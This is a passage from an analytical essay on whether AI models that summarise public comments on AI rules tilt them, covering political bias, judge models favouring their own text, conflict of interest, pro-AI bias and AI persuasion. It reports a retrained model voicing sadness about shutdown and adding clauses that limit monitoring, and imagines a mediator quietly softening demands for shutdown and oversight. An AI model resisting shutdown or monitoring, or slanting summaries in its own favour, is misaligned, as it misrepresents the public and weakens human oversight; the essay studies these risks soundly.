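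Of the results on summaries, this one comes closest to showing that a model tilts them toward its own view. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the political neutrality of two online encyclopedias, cites a consistent finding that most leading models, including Claude, give left-of-centre answers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Nannan Huang, Haytham Fayek and Xiuzhen Zhang (2024), who found a similar advantage for left-of-centre opinions when much older models summarised social media posts. Majority exaggeration is a less natural explanation for the Parliament result, because the largest group there was the centre-right European People's Party.

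Still, Cunningham and colleagues did not ask the models for their own positions on the issues debated. Their comparison of parties also did not control for language, although the Claude models represented speeches in languages other than English less faithfully. If more members of some parties spoke in English, language could explain some of the gap. Left-of-centre members may also have made more concrete proposals, which are easier to summarise. A stronger test would use speeches that differ only in which side they take.

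### How well judge models agree with people

Having a second model check a summary may not reliably catch a tilt. In DeliberationBank, general-purpose models judged the same summaries as human raters, with the same participants' opinions and guidelines. The models' judgements never correlated with the human ones above 0.4 on any of the four qualities. For how well a summary represented a person's opinion, the correlation was around 0.30 to 0.35 at best. DeliberationJudge, which was trained on human ratings, had an average correlation of about 0.48.

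These figures probably make judge models look somewhat worse than they are. Only one person rated each item, and two people with similar opinions might well give the same summary different marks, so no judge could match the ratings perfectly.

Averaging ratings improves agreement between model judges and people. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three judge models and three people each rated the political lean of 100 texts, and the models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the people's. Rating a text's lean is also easier than judging whether it represents someone, because it doesn't require comparing the text with what that person wrote.

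### Judge models and their own text

A language model used as a judge may overrate text like its own, even if it usually agrees with people. In 2024, Panickssery and co-workers found that language models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to rate them higher. Wataoka and co-workers linked this preference to familiarity, because judge models gave higher ratings to text they could easily predict.

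Newer models still have this preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. The team measured a model's bias toward its own answer by subtracting the rank it gave that answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. If the other seven ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, that model's bias is one place.

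All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was smaller, but still present, when the models judged simulated conversations with patients.

Comparing how different judges rank the same answer matters because a good model should often rank itself first. Claude Opus 5's bias was only 0.97 places, even though it placed its own answers above the competing ones in 99.4% of comparisons, because the other judges also ranked its answers best. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer higher in only 18.8% of comparisons, but it still placed its answers higher than the other judges did.

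Revealing the models' names slightly reduced their bias toward their own answers, so a preference for their own brand can't be the main cause. More likely, the models favored answers that matched their own style or their own idea of a good answer. Ansari and colleagues had not finished a review by doctors, so some of the models may have been right to favor their own answers.

The same problem can arise when the judge is a different model from the same family as the writer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of older open-weight models in 9,312 comparisons. No judge rated its own text, but answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges. Controlling for quality, including with human ratings, did not remove the difference.

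Text from a judge's own model family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, word by word. Controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%, which suggests that familiarity may matter but does not prove that it causes the preference.

Awuni and colleagues show that a common measure of family preference mostly reflects which model family writes better answers. The measure made Qwen look strongly biased and the Yi family look almost neutral, although the corrected preference was the same for both.

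However, not all models favour output from their own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Gemma and Llama judges slightly preferred feedback by smaller models from their own families, while a Qwen judge rated Qwen feedback more harshly than the other judges did.

These experiments suggest that a judge model would be a poor check on summaries written by a related model. A model that gives little weight to a point when it writes a summary will probably give it little weight again when it judges whether the summary is complete. But the experiments covered medical answers, general questions and feedback on stories, so they don't show that a judge model would approve a summary because the two share a political leaning.

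A judge model could also rate a mediator's polished paraphrase above a participant's own words. Ansari and colleagues cite Alvarez-Arenas and co-workers (2026), who found that judge models may rate AI-written medical answers above human ones, largely because of their length and wording. A judge with this bias might score "AI should never control humans" below a longer, softer sentence about meaningful oversight.

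### Whether newer models are more even-handed

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, and developers have since worked to reduce political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the goal of no political bias in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models on the company's own test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). GPT-5 stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones.

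The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI found signs of political bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't show how often answers about politics are biased. The test used OpenAI's own definitions of bias and mainly covered US issues in English.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presented a test built on pairs of opposing requests. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that a US health insurance law strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that it weakens it. A model scores well if it puts equal effort into both. Fortune (2025) lists the results:

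| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the grading, so it judged its own answers along with its competitors'. Two competitors still scored higher than Claude, which makes crude favouritism unlikely. Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader on 250 prompts, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them politely failed to do what the user had asked. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes.

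Independent studies are less favourable than the companies' own tests. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* still describes most leading models as left of centre in 2026. It cites conflicting evidence on Grok, which some studies place with the left-leaning majority and another found to be the only right-leaning model of eight. The independent studies and the companies' tests can both be right, because a model may lean left in its own answers and still argue either side well when asked.

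The editing experiment partly supports the objection. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma did on feminism and climate change. But on four of the five topics in the table above, Luna's reversals mostly went in the same direction as Gemma's. On gun control, it still turned a fifth of the opposing posts into supporting ones.

Larger models were not reliably better either. The larger versions of Gemma and Llama reversed fewer posts against feminism than their smaller versions, but the larger Qwen3 model reversed more (36%, compared with 30%).

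Larger models seem to be more reliable judges in general. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used an automated search for features that mislead judge models, such as unusual information that makes a wrong answer look better. They found 48 such biases in the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested, 27 in a medium-sized one and 19 in the largest. But Ansari and colleagues found clear self-preference in GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which are much newer and more capable, so this bias has not disappeared as models have improved.

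The developers' tests also measure a different task from the mediator's. A model can write equally good essays for and against gun control and still drop more of one side's comments from a summary. Of the faults OpenAI found in GPT-5, unequal coverage of the two sides would matter most for a mediator. The most biased answers came from emotionally charged prompts, and comments from the public are often emotionally charged.

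## Conflict of interest when the rules bind the mediator

The third premise of the argument is that, when people deliberate about how AI should behave, the mediator's tilt favours what AI systems or their makers prefer. People who believe this usually point to a conflict of interest, since the model may later have to follow the resulting rules and its developer may have to pay for them. A model that drops comments about tariffs or gun control usually has nothing obvious to gain from it. A conflict of interest is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the mediator tilts or by how much, and ethicists and constitutional lawyers disagree about how much should follow from it.

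### What counts as a conflict of interest

*Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"* discusses an engineering professor who plans to apply for a university research grant. A vice-president wants the professor to join the committee that awards the grants, and suggests sitting out the decision on the professor's own application. Davis, a philosopher, thinks this leaves most of the problem in place. The money is limited, so the professor gains whenever the committee rejects a rival. The professor might judge the rivals too harshly, or notice the temptation and be too lenient, and Davis writes that "even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve".

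Davis defines a conflict of interest as a duty to exercise judgment on another's behalf combined with an interest that tends to make that judgment less reliable. Adding up votes takes almost no judgment, but a mediator must exercise a good deal of it to decide whether people want a ban on AI control or "meaningful oversight". Davis and Johnston (2009) write in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions* that a conflict makes judgment unreliable "just when reliability is needed".

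The professor's case also shows that a conflict of interest does not determine the direction of the error. Suppose a developer trains its model hard to avoid sounding self-serving. The model might then soften complaints about AI in half of its summaries and sharpen them by the same amount in the other half. The average tilt would be zero, so the third premise would be false, but every summary would misreport what people said.

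The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, describes a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. A doctor who buys shares in a drug company therefore has a conflict even if the shares never affect a prescription, and saying so does not accuse the doctor of wrongdoing.

Doctors sometimes object that people should look at their decisions rather than their conflicts of interest. The National Academies reply that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that trying would be slow and intrusive, and that most patients can't tell whether a decision was sound. Many decisions also have respectable reasons on each side.

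Most of this applies less to a language model, because a researcher can give it the same comments a thousand times, changing only whether they concern AI. This invades nobody's privacy, and it can't be done with a doctor, who can't treat the same patient repeatedly with and without the shares. We should therefore rely less on the mere existence of a conflict when we can run such a test. But the researcher needs the model and instructions that the deliberation used. In Canada's consultation, outsiders had no access to the prompts, so the conflict itself was among the few things they could assess.

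### The rule against judging one's own cause

The old legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, "no one should be judge in their own cause", addresses this worry. The leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610. A chartered college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and apparently received part of the fines. Chief Justice Coke objected that this made the college's officers both judges and parties. A developer is in a rather similar position when it writes rules for its own model, invites comments on them and has the model summarise the comments.

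Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim that no one should judge their own cause a "half-truth". American legislators set their own salaries, judges decide cases about judges' pay, and agencies rule on cases they brought under regulations they wrote. Vermeule thinks constitutions are often right to allow this. Critics who point out that somebody is judging their own cause must therefore also show that the conflict is avoidable and that avoiding it would do more good than harm.

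Some conflicts of interest are unavoidable because nobody impartial exists. For example, somebody must have the last word on the limits of the courts' power, and whether that is a court or a legislature, it will be ruling on the extent of its own power. Under the "rule of necessity", American judges may hear a case in which they have an interest if virtually every other available judge has the same interest and the case would otherwise go unheard (Bayer, 2007, *The Rule of Necessity*).

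An AI developer could plead necessity, arguing that people have a stake in rules about AI too. In *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, a survey of 51,993 Americans, Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% worry about AI displacing jobs, and a human summariser may well share that worry. But people's interests differ, so a varied team could offset some of them. People could also do the work without a model. A team of 20 working full time could read the 81,000 interview replies once in less than four weeks. The team would be expensive, because it would need to understand 70 languages and analyse the replies as well as read them, so the developer's case for using a model rests on cost rather than necessity.

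The drawbacks of an impartial decision-maker can still be a good reason to accept a conflict of interest. Vermeule argues that such a decision-maker may lack expertise or "energy", his term for the motivation to act at all. Both concerns apply here to some extent. Anthropic's staff knew that their 2023 training method needed rules phrased as comparisons, while an outsider might not have known this and might have drafted flat prohibitions. Developers also ran three of the four large exercises described earlier. If a rule had barred them from consulting the public about their own products, perhaps nobody would have done so.

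Vermeule also suggests leaving a decision with an interested party while making abuse harder. The framers of the US Constitution let each house of Congress expel its own members, but required a two-thirds vote so that a bare majority could not throw out its opponents. A developer might likewise keep its mediator and accept an outside check on the result.

But this defence of self-judging seems weaker for AI mediators than for legislatures. Legislators who raise their own pay have to do it in the open. One delegate at the Constitutional Convention worried that public pressure would lead legislators to set their pay too low. A mediator can change "never" to "rarely" in the middle of a long summary, where few people will look.

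### Whether a model can have a conflict without interests

Davis's definition requires an interest, and it is unclear whether language models have any. If interests depend on feelings, the evidence so far mostly suggests that models lack interests. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked open-weight models many questions about sentience and checked the answers with "truth-classifiers", tools meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. The paper concludes that the results count against sentience in these models, but this conclusion depends on the classifiers' accuracy and doesn't cover the leading commercial models.

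Some ethicists would say that a model without interests or desires can't have a conflict of interest, however badly it summarises. *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004), a review essay, defends a definition on which a conflict requires a personal interest, or a desire to help or harm somebody, that makes a duty difficult to carry out. The essay imagines a man who is completely indifferent to his own daughter. If his duties clash with her interests, he has only an apparent conflict, because her interests don't make his duties harder for him to carry out.

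Davis gives a broader account, in which an engineer lacks independence if "pressures, loyalties, commitments, or the like" make her less likely to do the job as a competent colleague would. Training could plausibly produce something like such a pressure even in a model that feels nothing. This broader account is more useful to participants, because a distorted summary misrepresents them equally whether or not the model cares about the outcome.

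It seems sensible to reserve the term "conflict of interest" for distortions that depend on how the rules would affect the model or its maker. This would exclude simple bias, such as that of a thermometer that always reads two degrees high.

There are three ways in which a mediator might come to favour AI. Training may have given the model preferences about its own treatment, it may have learned a general lean in favour of AI, or its developer may have money at stake. Critics often run these together, but they would affect different comments, as some invented examples show:

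| Comment from the public | Preferences about its own treatment | General lean in favour of AI | Developer's commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Staff should monitor the chatbot's private reasoning" | Likely to soften it | Little effect | Little effect |
| "Schools should not replace lessons with AI" | Little effect | Likely to soften it | Likely to soften it |
| "AI companies should pay when a chatbot's advice injures someone" | Little effect | Unclear | Likely to soften it |

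### Preferences about its own treatment

A model could have reason to dislike many of the measures that people might demand, if it can dislike anything. Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that restrictions limit a model's freedom, monitoring might violate its privacy, and shutting it down could, on some views, be equivalent to killing it.

*Consciousness Cluster* describes the most relevant experiment. GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. The researchers trained it on 600 examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings, while still identifying itself as an AI. They tested 20 preferences that the examples had not mentioned. The retrained model sometimes expressed sadness about shutdown, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said that AI systems deserve moral consideration. Two open-weight models shifted in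 the same directions, though less strongly. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 showed a similar pattern without retraining.

In one task, a simulated user asked the retrained GPT-4.1 to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI models' reasoning as a safety measure, and the model sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring. It did so openly, and the researchers don't regard this as misbehaviour, because the user had asked for the model's own contribution. The retrained models otherwise remained helpful and acted on their new preferences only when explicitly invited to.

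A mediator, by contrast, is supposed to pass on other people's contributions. The same clauses would seriously distort a summary of public comments. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model softens comments about its own constraints when it summarises them. This is the most important gap in the evidence for the third premise.

There are reasons to expect either result. The retrained models did not subvert tasks, and the researchers caution that a model's stated preferences don't always predict its behaviour. But a summary involves hundreds of small choices of wording, and editing experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues showed that models can shift a text's position even when told to preserve its meaning. In 2026, researchers also reported that some models reasoned during training about how their answers would affect their own or later models' values.

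Researchers could adapt the paired-comment test described earlier. One set of comments could demand that staff be able to monitor the model summarizing them and switch it off at any time, and a second set could make the same demands, word for word, about a bank's fraud-detection software. People who did not know which model had written each summary could then rate how strict the demands sounded. Researchers could run the test on both the original GPT-4.1 and the version retrained to claim to be conscious. If only the retrained version softened the comments about itself, preferences about its own treatment would be the likely explanation.

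### Consulting the model and letting it report

Anthropic consults its models about the rules it gives them, as it did with drafts of the 2026 constitution. This is compatible with the own-cause maxim, which doesn't forbid hearing an interested party. Legal tradition pairs the maxim with the principle that a judge should hear both sides. A court listens to the defendant because the defendant has a stake in the outcome, and it doesn't let the defendant write the judgment for the same reason.

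The practical argument for hearing the model is that its comments may reveal how it will interpret a rule. If it reads "least likely to control humans" as a reason not to remind a forgetful user to take their medicine, the drafters would want to know before training. The moral argument is that if there is some chance that a model has interests, the people who write its rules should probably find out what it would object to, since asking takes little effort.

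A model's agreement is hard to interpret, as Mythos Preview's endorsement of the constitution illustrated, and Anthropic can't treat it as ordinary consent. Training on a document presumably makes a model more likely to approve of it, so its objections may be more informative than its agreement. An objection that remains after this training at least shows the drafters where the model's behaviour doesn't match their text.

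None of this is an argument for having the model report what participants said. Readers can allow for Claude's stake when it comments under its own name, but when it summarises what a thousand people said, readers assume the opinions are the participants'. For instance, Claude might suggest that "AI should never control humans" needs an exception for software that assigns warehouse shifts. That could be helpful in a signed comment, but in a summary it would look like something the public had asked for.

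Claude helped write the 2026 constitution, but this doesn't misrepresent anyone because the document doesn't claim to record public opinion. Anthropic also hopes that its discussions with religious and cross-cultural groups might inform the document. If Claude drafted passages based on those discussions, readers would need a way to tell the participants' ideas from Claude's.

### A learned lean in favour of AI

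A model with no preference about itself could also favour AI because it learned from text that is enthusiastic about the technology. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) looked for this bias in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in January 2026 and which they later updated with newer models. Across three experiments, they tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3.

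In the first experiment, the researchers wrote 100 prompts requesting five ranked recommendations on investments, fields of study, careers or startups. None of the prompts mentioned AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place, with an average rank of 1.23 when it appeared. It was in nearly every list about startups or study, but only 41% of those about investments. Trabelsi and colleagues do not call this result a bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. They also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options at present, and AI may well be a reasonable answer.

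The second experiment compared the models' salary estimates with US government records. The researchers matched 1,002 jobs with AI-related titles to the same number of other jobs by occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. The models overestimated pay by an average of 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

They then took 495 pairs of jobs and swapped the titles, keeping the other details in the prompt fixed. The AI-related title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, but in the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. Predictions under the AI title were therefore about 7% higher than the records would justify (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.07).

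This is the strongest of the three results, because only the title changed. But the benchmark records give the "prevailing wage", a standard rate for a type of job in a given area, and employers may pay more than that. If they often do so for AI specialists, the models' estimates could be closer to real salaries than they look. The researchers also replaced whole titles, so some of the effect may come from words other than "AI".

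In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university programmes award. Their estimates were 28% more inflated for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes, a figure that is easy to misread as a pay gap. If a model correctly guessed 20 for a computing programme, it would guess about 26 for a comparable AI programme that had also awarded 20.

The 28% estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 46%. The true number was zero in about a third of the records, which makes proportional errors hard to measure, so the researchers had to add one to every count. Among programmes with a record for the previous year, the gap fell to about 15%. Still, all 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and the credentials experiments, so a quirk of one company's training is an unlikely explanation.

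Older experiments found that models also favour text written by AI. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between products described in two advertisements, one written by a person and one by a model. GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 advertisement 88% of the time. Human research assistants, who compared the descriptions themselves, preferred the GPT-4 version 28% of the time. The gap was much smaller for abstracts of scientific papers, where GPT-4 favoured the GPT-4 version 77% of the time and people did so 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues call that result inconclusive because GPT-4 may have written better abstracts. The human samples were small, and the models are now several generations old.

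Such a preference could matter if some members of the public use a chatbot to write their comments, because a mediator might give those comments more weight, and the people who wrote them may not be typical. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI daily both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than others did and were much less inclined to want AI development slowed. The mediator might therefore give less weight to calls for a slowdown.

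But these heavy users supported government involvement in AI at about the same rate as everyone else (74%, compared with 71%), so many people are enthusiastic about AI without opposing rules for it. Models' answers could show the same pattern. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which models gave more positive answers than people did about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. There seems to be very little research on how models answer questions about regulating AI, so it is not yet known whether their answers would also favour light regulation.

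The lean also varies with how it is measured. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models to rate how far they trusted human experts and algorithms on various tasks, and the models rated the human experts higher. When the models instead saw examples of how well each had performed, the results did not match these ratings. Trabelsi and colleagues cite the work as evidence that models may favour algorithms in practice. A researcher who simply asked a mediator about its attitude to AI could therefore get the direction of its bias wrong.

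Estimating salaries is also very different from summarising comments. A model estimating a salary has to fill a gap in its information, and a general association between AI and success can easily fill it, whereas a model summarising comments has the text to work from. The lean seems most likely to matter where the comments are ambiguous, for example when the model has to decide whether "AI tutors worry me" is an objection to the technology or a request for better tutors.

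### The developer's commercial stake

The developer clearly has an interest in the outcome, whatever is going on inside the model. When Anthropic asked Americans what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put holding AI companies legally liable for harm among their top three choices, 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. All of these could cost developers money, so a company that reports such views has a financial stake in what it reports.

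The stake can influence a summary through ordinary decisions by staff, who choose the questions, write the model's instructions and define its categories. If they set up a category called "accountability", a demand that companies pay compensation might be grouped with requests for clearer terms of service. The summary might then say only that participants "value accountability", even if nobody planned this. According to the National Academies, research suggests that even small gifts may influence professional decisions, and that people may be unaware of the influence.

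The direction of any commercial bias is harder to predict. In the post presenting its survey, Anthropic also mentions its own proposals for mandatory independent safety tests and for government power to block or recall dangerous AI systems. A company might support such rules because it thinks they are right, because it expects to cope with them better than its competitors, or both. Its model's summaries could then exaggerate public support for some kinds of regulation while understating support for liability. Anyone testing for this bias would have to work out what each company stands to gain from each rule.

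Public trust is a separate problem. Only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey said that they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution on the list:

| Institution | Share who trust it to make these decisions |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
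| AI companies | 15% |

YouGov collected the answers online in November and December 2025 and weighted them to match the US population aged 16 and over. Anthropic has a conflict of interest here too, since it chose the questions and wrote up the results. But the result is unflattering to AI companies, so a bias in their favour is unlikely to explain it.

In a seven-country survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents on average preferred that governments, rather than private actors, have authority over AI. Brazilian respondents, however, slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

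The 15% figure matters because conflict of interest rules also exist to protect confidence. The National Academies point out that people may reject even a valid decision if whoever made it had an obvious interest in the outcome. Developers consult the public partly so that people will accept the rules, and people who don't trust a company might not accept them even if the company's own model summarises their views accurately. The figure doesn't show that companies misreport what the public tells them, and the question was about making decisions rather than summarising opinions.

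## Whether participants' approval corrects a tilted mediator

The fourth premise of the argument is that participants' approval fails to correct a mediator's tilt, which survives into the final rules. The opposing defence of AI mediation is that a tilt in the drafting does no harm if participants read the result and endorse it, just as a tenant who reads and signs a petition adopts its words, whoever wrote them.

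In the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, the Habermas Machine's designers defend their system, roughly, by describing its statements as proposals, which participants criticise, refine and then approve or reject.

Participants' approval works well as a defence against large tilts. If most participants had asked for strict limits on AI and a draft contained none, they would presumably vote it down. Small tilts are harder to catch, because people can find a text acceptable even if it isn't what they asked for.

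### When approval counts as a check

Approval can correct a mediator only if four conditions hold:

1. Participants see the final text. In the 2023 experiment, staff changed "never" to "least likely" after the vote, so nobody had approved the second wording. OpenAI didn't show participants its final proposals in 2025 either.
2. They can compare it with alternatives. Someone who sees one draft can judge whether it is acceptable, but not whether a better one was available.
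3. They can reject it, and they know what happens if they do. If a company's own rules would then stay in force, people may approve a poor draft because it is a slight improvement.
4. The mediator has not changed their views in a way that produces the approval. Otherwise a high approval rate may only show how influential the mediator was.

The Habermas Machine comes closer to this than most processes, but its final vote is between the first winner and the revised statement, so a person who dislikes both can only pick the one they dislike less. The result also had no political consequences, and the designers list as an open question whether people would take part in good faith if it did.

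Tessler and colleagues built the machine "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings". High approval therefore shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the statements are faithful, just as exam marks are weaker evidence of knowledge when teachers have drilled the class on past papers.

### Two drafts with the same approval

Imagine that 100 people deliberate about whether an AI model may refuse a request to shut down, and the mediator writes two drafts:

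- Draft A: "An AI model must shut down whenever its operator asks."
- Draft B: "An AI model must shut down when its operator asks, unless it judges that this would endanger people."

Of 100 people, 50 approve both drafts, 20 approve only A, 20 approve only B and 10 approve neither. Each draft has 70% approval, but B lets the model decide in the cases where people might disagree with it.

If 65 of the participants had originally written that a model must always obey a shutdown request, and ten had mentioned emergencies, draft A would be closer to what they said. Draft B would be closer if those numbers were reversed. But approval could be 70% for each draft in both cases, because people often accept an exception they didn't ask for, or accept a rule without the exception they had in mind. The approval figures can't show which draft is more faithful, so the drafter chooses. Because it can truthfully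 report 70% approval for either draft, a mediator that favoured B for its own reasons could publish B without deceiving anybody.

Asking people to choose between the drafts would help. If 40 of the 50 who approve both prefer A, then A wins by 60 votes to 30. This result would largely support the defence, since participants who knowingly prefer a draft have little reason to complain that it departs from their first comments. But if the mediator had written two versions of B instead, participants could only have chosen between exceptions.

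A drafter's choices between acceptable wordings can add up across a document, even if the choice may hardly matter for a single rule when most people can live with either draft. The 2023 public constitution had 75 principles. A drafter who picked the more lenient acceptable wording every time could produce a document that clearly leaned towards AI, even though participants had approved every line. Participants would probably need to compare the whole document with another complete version to notice the lean.

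### Whether a mediator seems more objective than it is

People may also approve a text because of who they think wrote it. In May 2025 the journal *Science* published a letter about the Habermas Machine by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they are concerned that perceived objectivity influenced how participants evaluated the process. People may trust the machine because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the models. Cohen and Kugelberg call for research into how such perceptions affect the outcome.

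A participant might accept a group statement without question, not realising that a different voting rule could have picked a different statement. Tessler and colleagues report that participants in the experiments rated the machine's statements as less biased than those by human mediators. But participants never talked to one another, so while each could compare the statement with their own opinion, they had little basis for judging whether it was fair to everybody else.

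Other experiments give this worry some support. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model tried to change people's minds on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and, as a result, changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance, so they may have seen no point in arguing.

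This matters for the Habermas Machine because its second round depends on participants' critiques. If people argue less with an AI, they may send it fewer or milder objections, and the revised statement would keep more of the first draft's tilt. But the effect might be weaker with a mediator than with Tomaino's chatbot, because participants can see the mediator change its text when they object.

Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes related experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view, and less hostile to the other side, when they believed the message came from an AI. But Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which whether the label named an AI or a human expert made no difference to a message's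 persuasiveness, although most participants believed the label.

These results may be compatible. Tomaino's explanation would not apply to Hedrih's case, because nobody can argue back against a single written message. Being open to a view is also different from adopting it. A more direct experiment for mediators would give two sets of participants the same group statement, tell one set that a model wrote it and the other that a person did, and compare their approval.

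The machine's designers don't seem to have published a reply to Cohen and Kugelberg. Their Knight paper, which they first presented a month before the letter appeared, comes closest to one. Participants said that most of the time they felt they had affected the outcome, and that they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The team also found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs.

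The last point is the strongest because it doesn't rely on participants noticing anything, but it isn't decisive. The method for placing texts between "agree" and "disagree" was fairly imprecise and could have missed a small effect. The point also concerns people's beliefs about the issue, and someone can approve a slightly tilted text without changing their beliefs. Two of the designers, Bakker and Tessler, have acknowledged elsewhere that an AI mediator can unintentionally favour some viewpoints, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*.

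Some people distrust algorithms even when the algorithms outperform humans, and the designers also worry that these people might reject a fair statement because a machine wrote it. Approval would then be unreliable for fair statements as well as tilted ones.

### Influence without an attempt to persuade

Mediators are not normally instructed to change anyone's mind, but the models in most experiments on AI and opinion are. These experiments are therefore better evidence of what a mediator could do than of what it usually does.

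The largest effects come from open argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to persuade others of positions on UK policy in text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more. Among participants who had started out opposed, 48% supported the position after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

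The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had received extra coaching. These limits therefore made the AI less persuasive, but they didn't make it harmless.

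A group statement is one text, with no back-and-forth and no instruction to persuade, so it should have far less effect than these conversations. An AI that interviews participants or answers their questions as an expert is much closer to Hackenburg's set-up, particularly if it gives long answers.

Covert argument had much less effect in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

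This is reassuring about a slight lean in everyday chatbots, but less so about mediators. The policy may rarely have come up in ordinary use, whereas a deliberation is about the disputed question throughout. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Organisers can't force anyone either, but people who have agreed to take part will normally read whatever the mediator sends them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the effects seen in experiments have appeared in the wider world, and part of the reason may be that people in experiments also pay more attention to what they are sent than ordinary users do.

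Writing assistants can shift opinions without arguing in conversation. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant configured to favour one answer. The assistant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

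*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found the same effect in a later pair of experiments with 2,582 people, on questions such as the death penalty. If someone began "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with a constitutional argument against executions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards it. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

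That last figure counts against relying on approval as a check, because most people did not object to suggestions that were deliberately one-sided. Something similar could happen when an AI helps participants phrase their comments, or when they edit a draft it wrote. The assistant was strongly biased, so a mediator with a mild, accidental lean would presumably have a smaller effect, but participants would also find that lean harder to spot.

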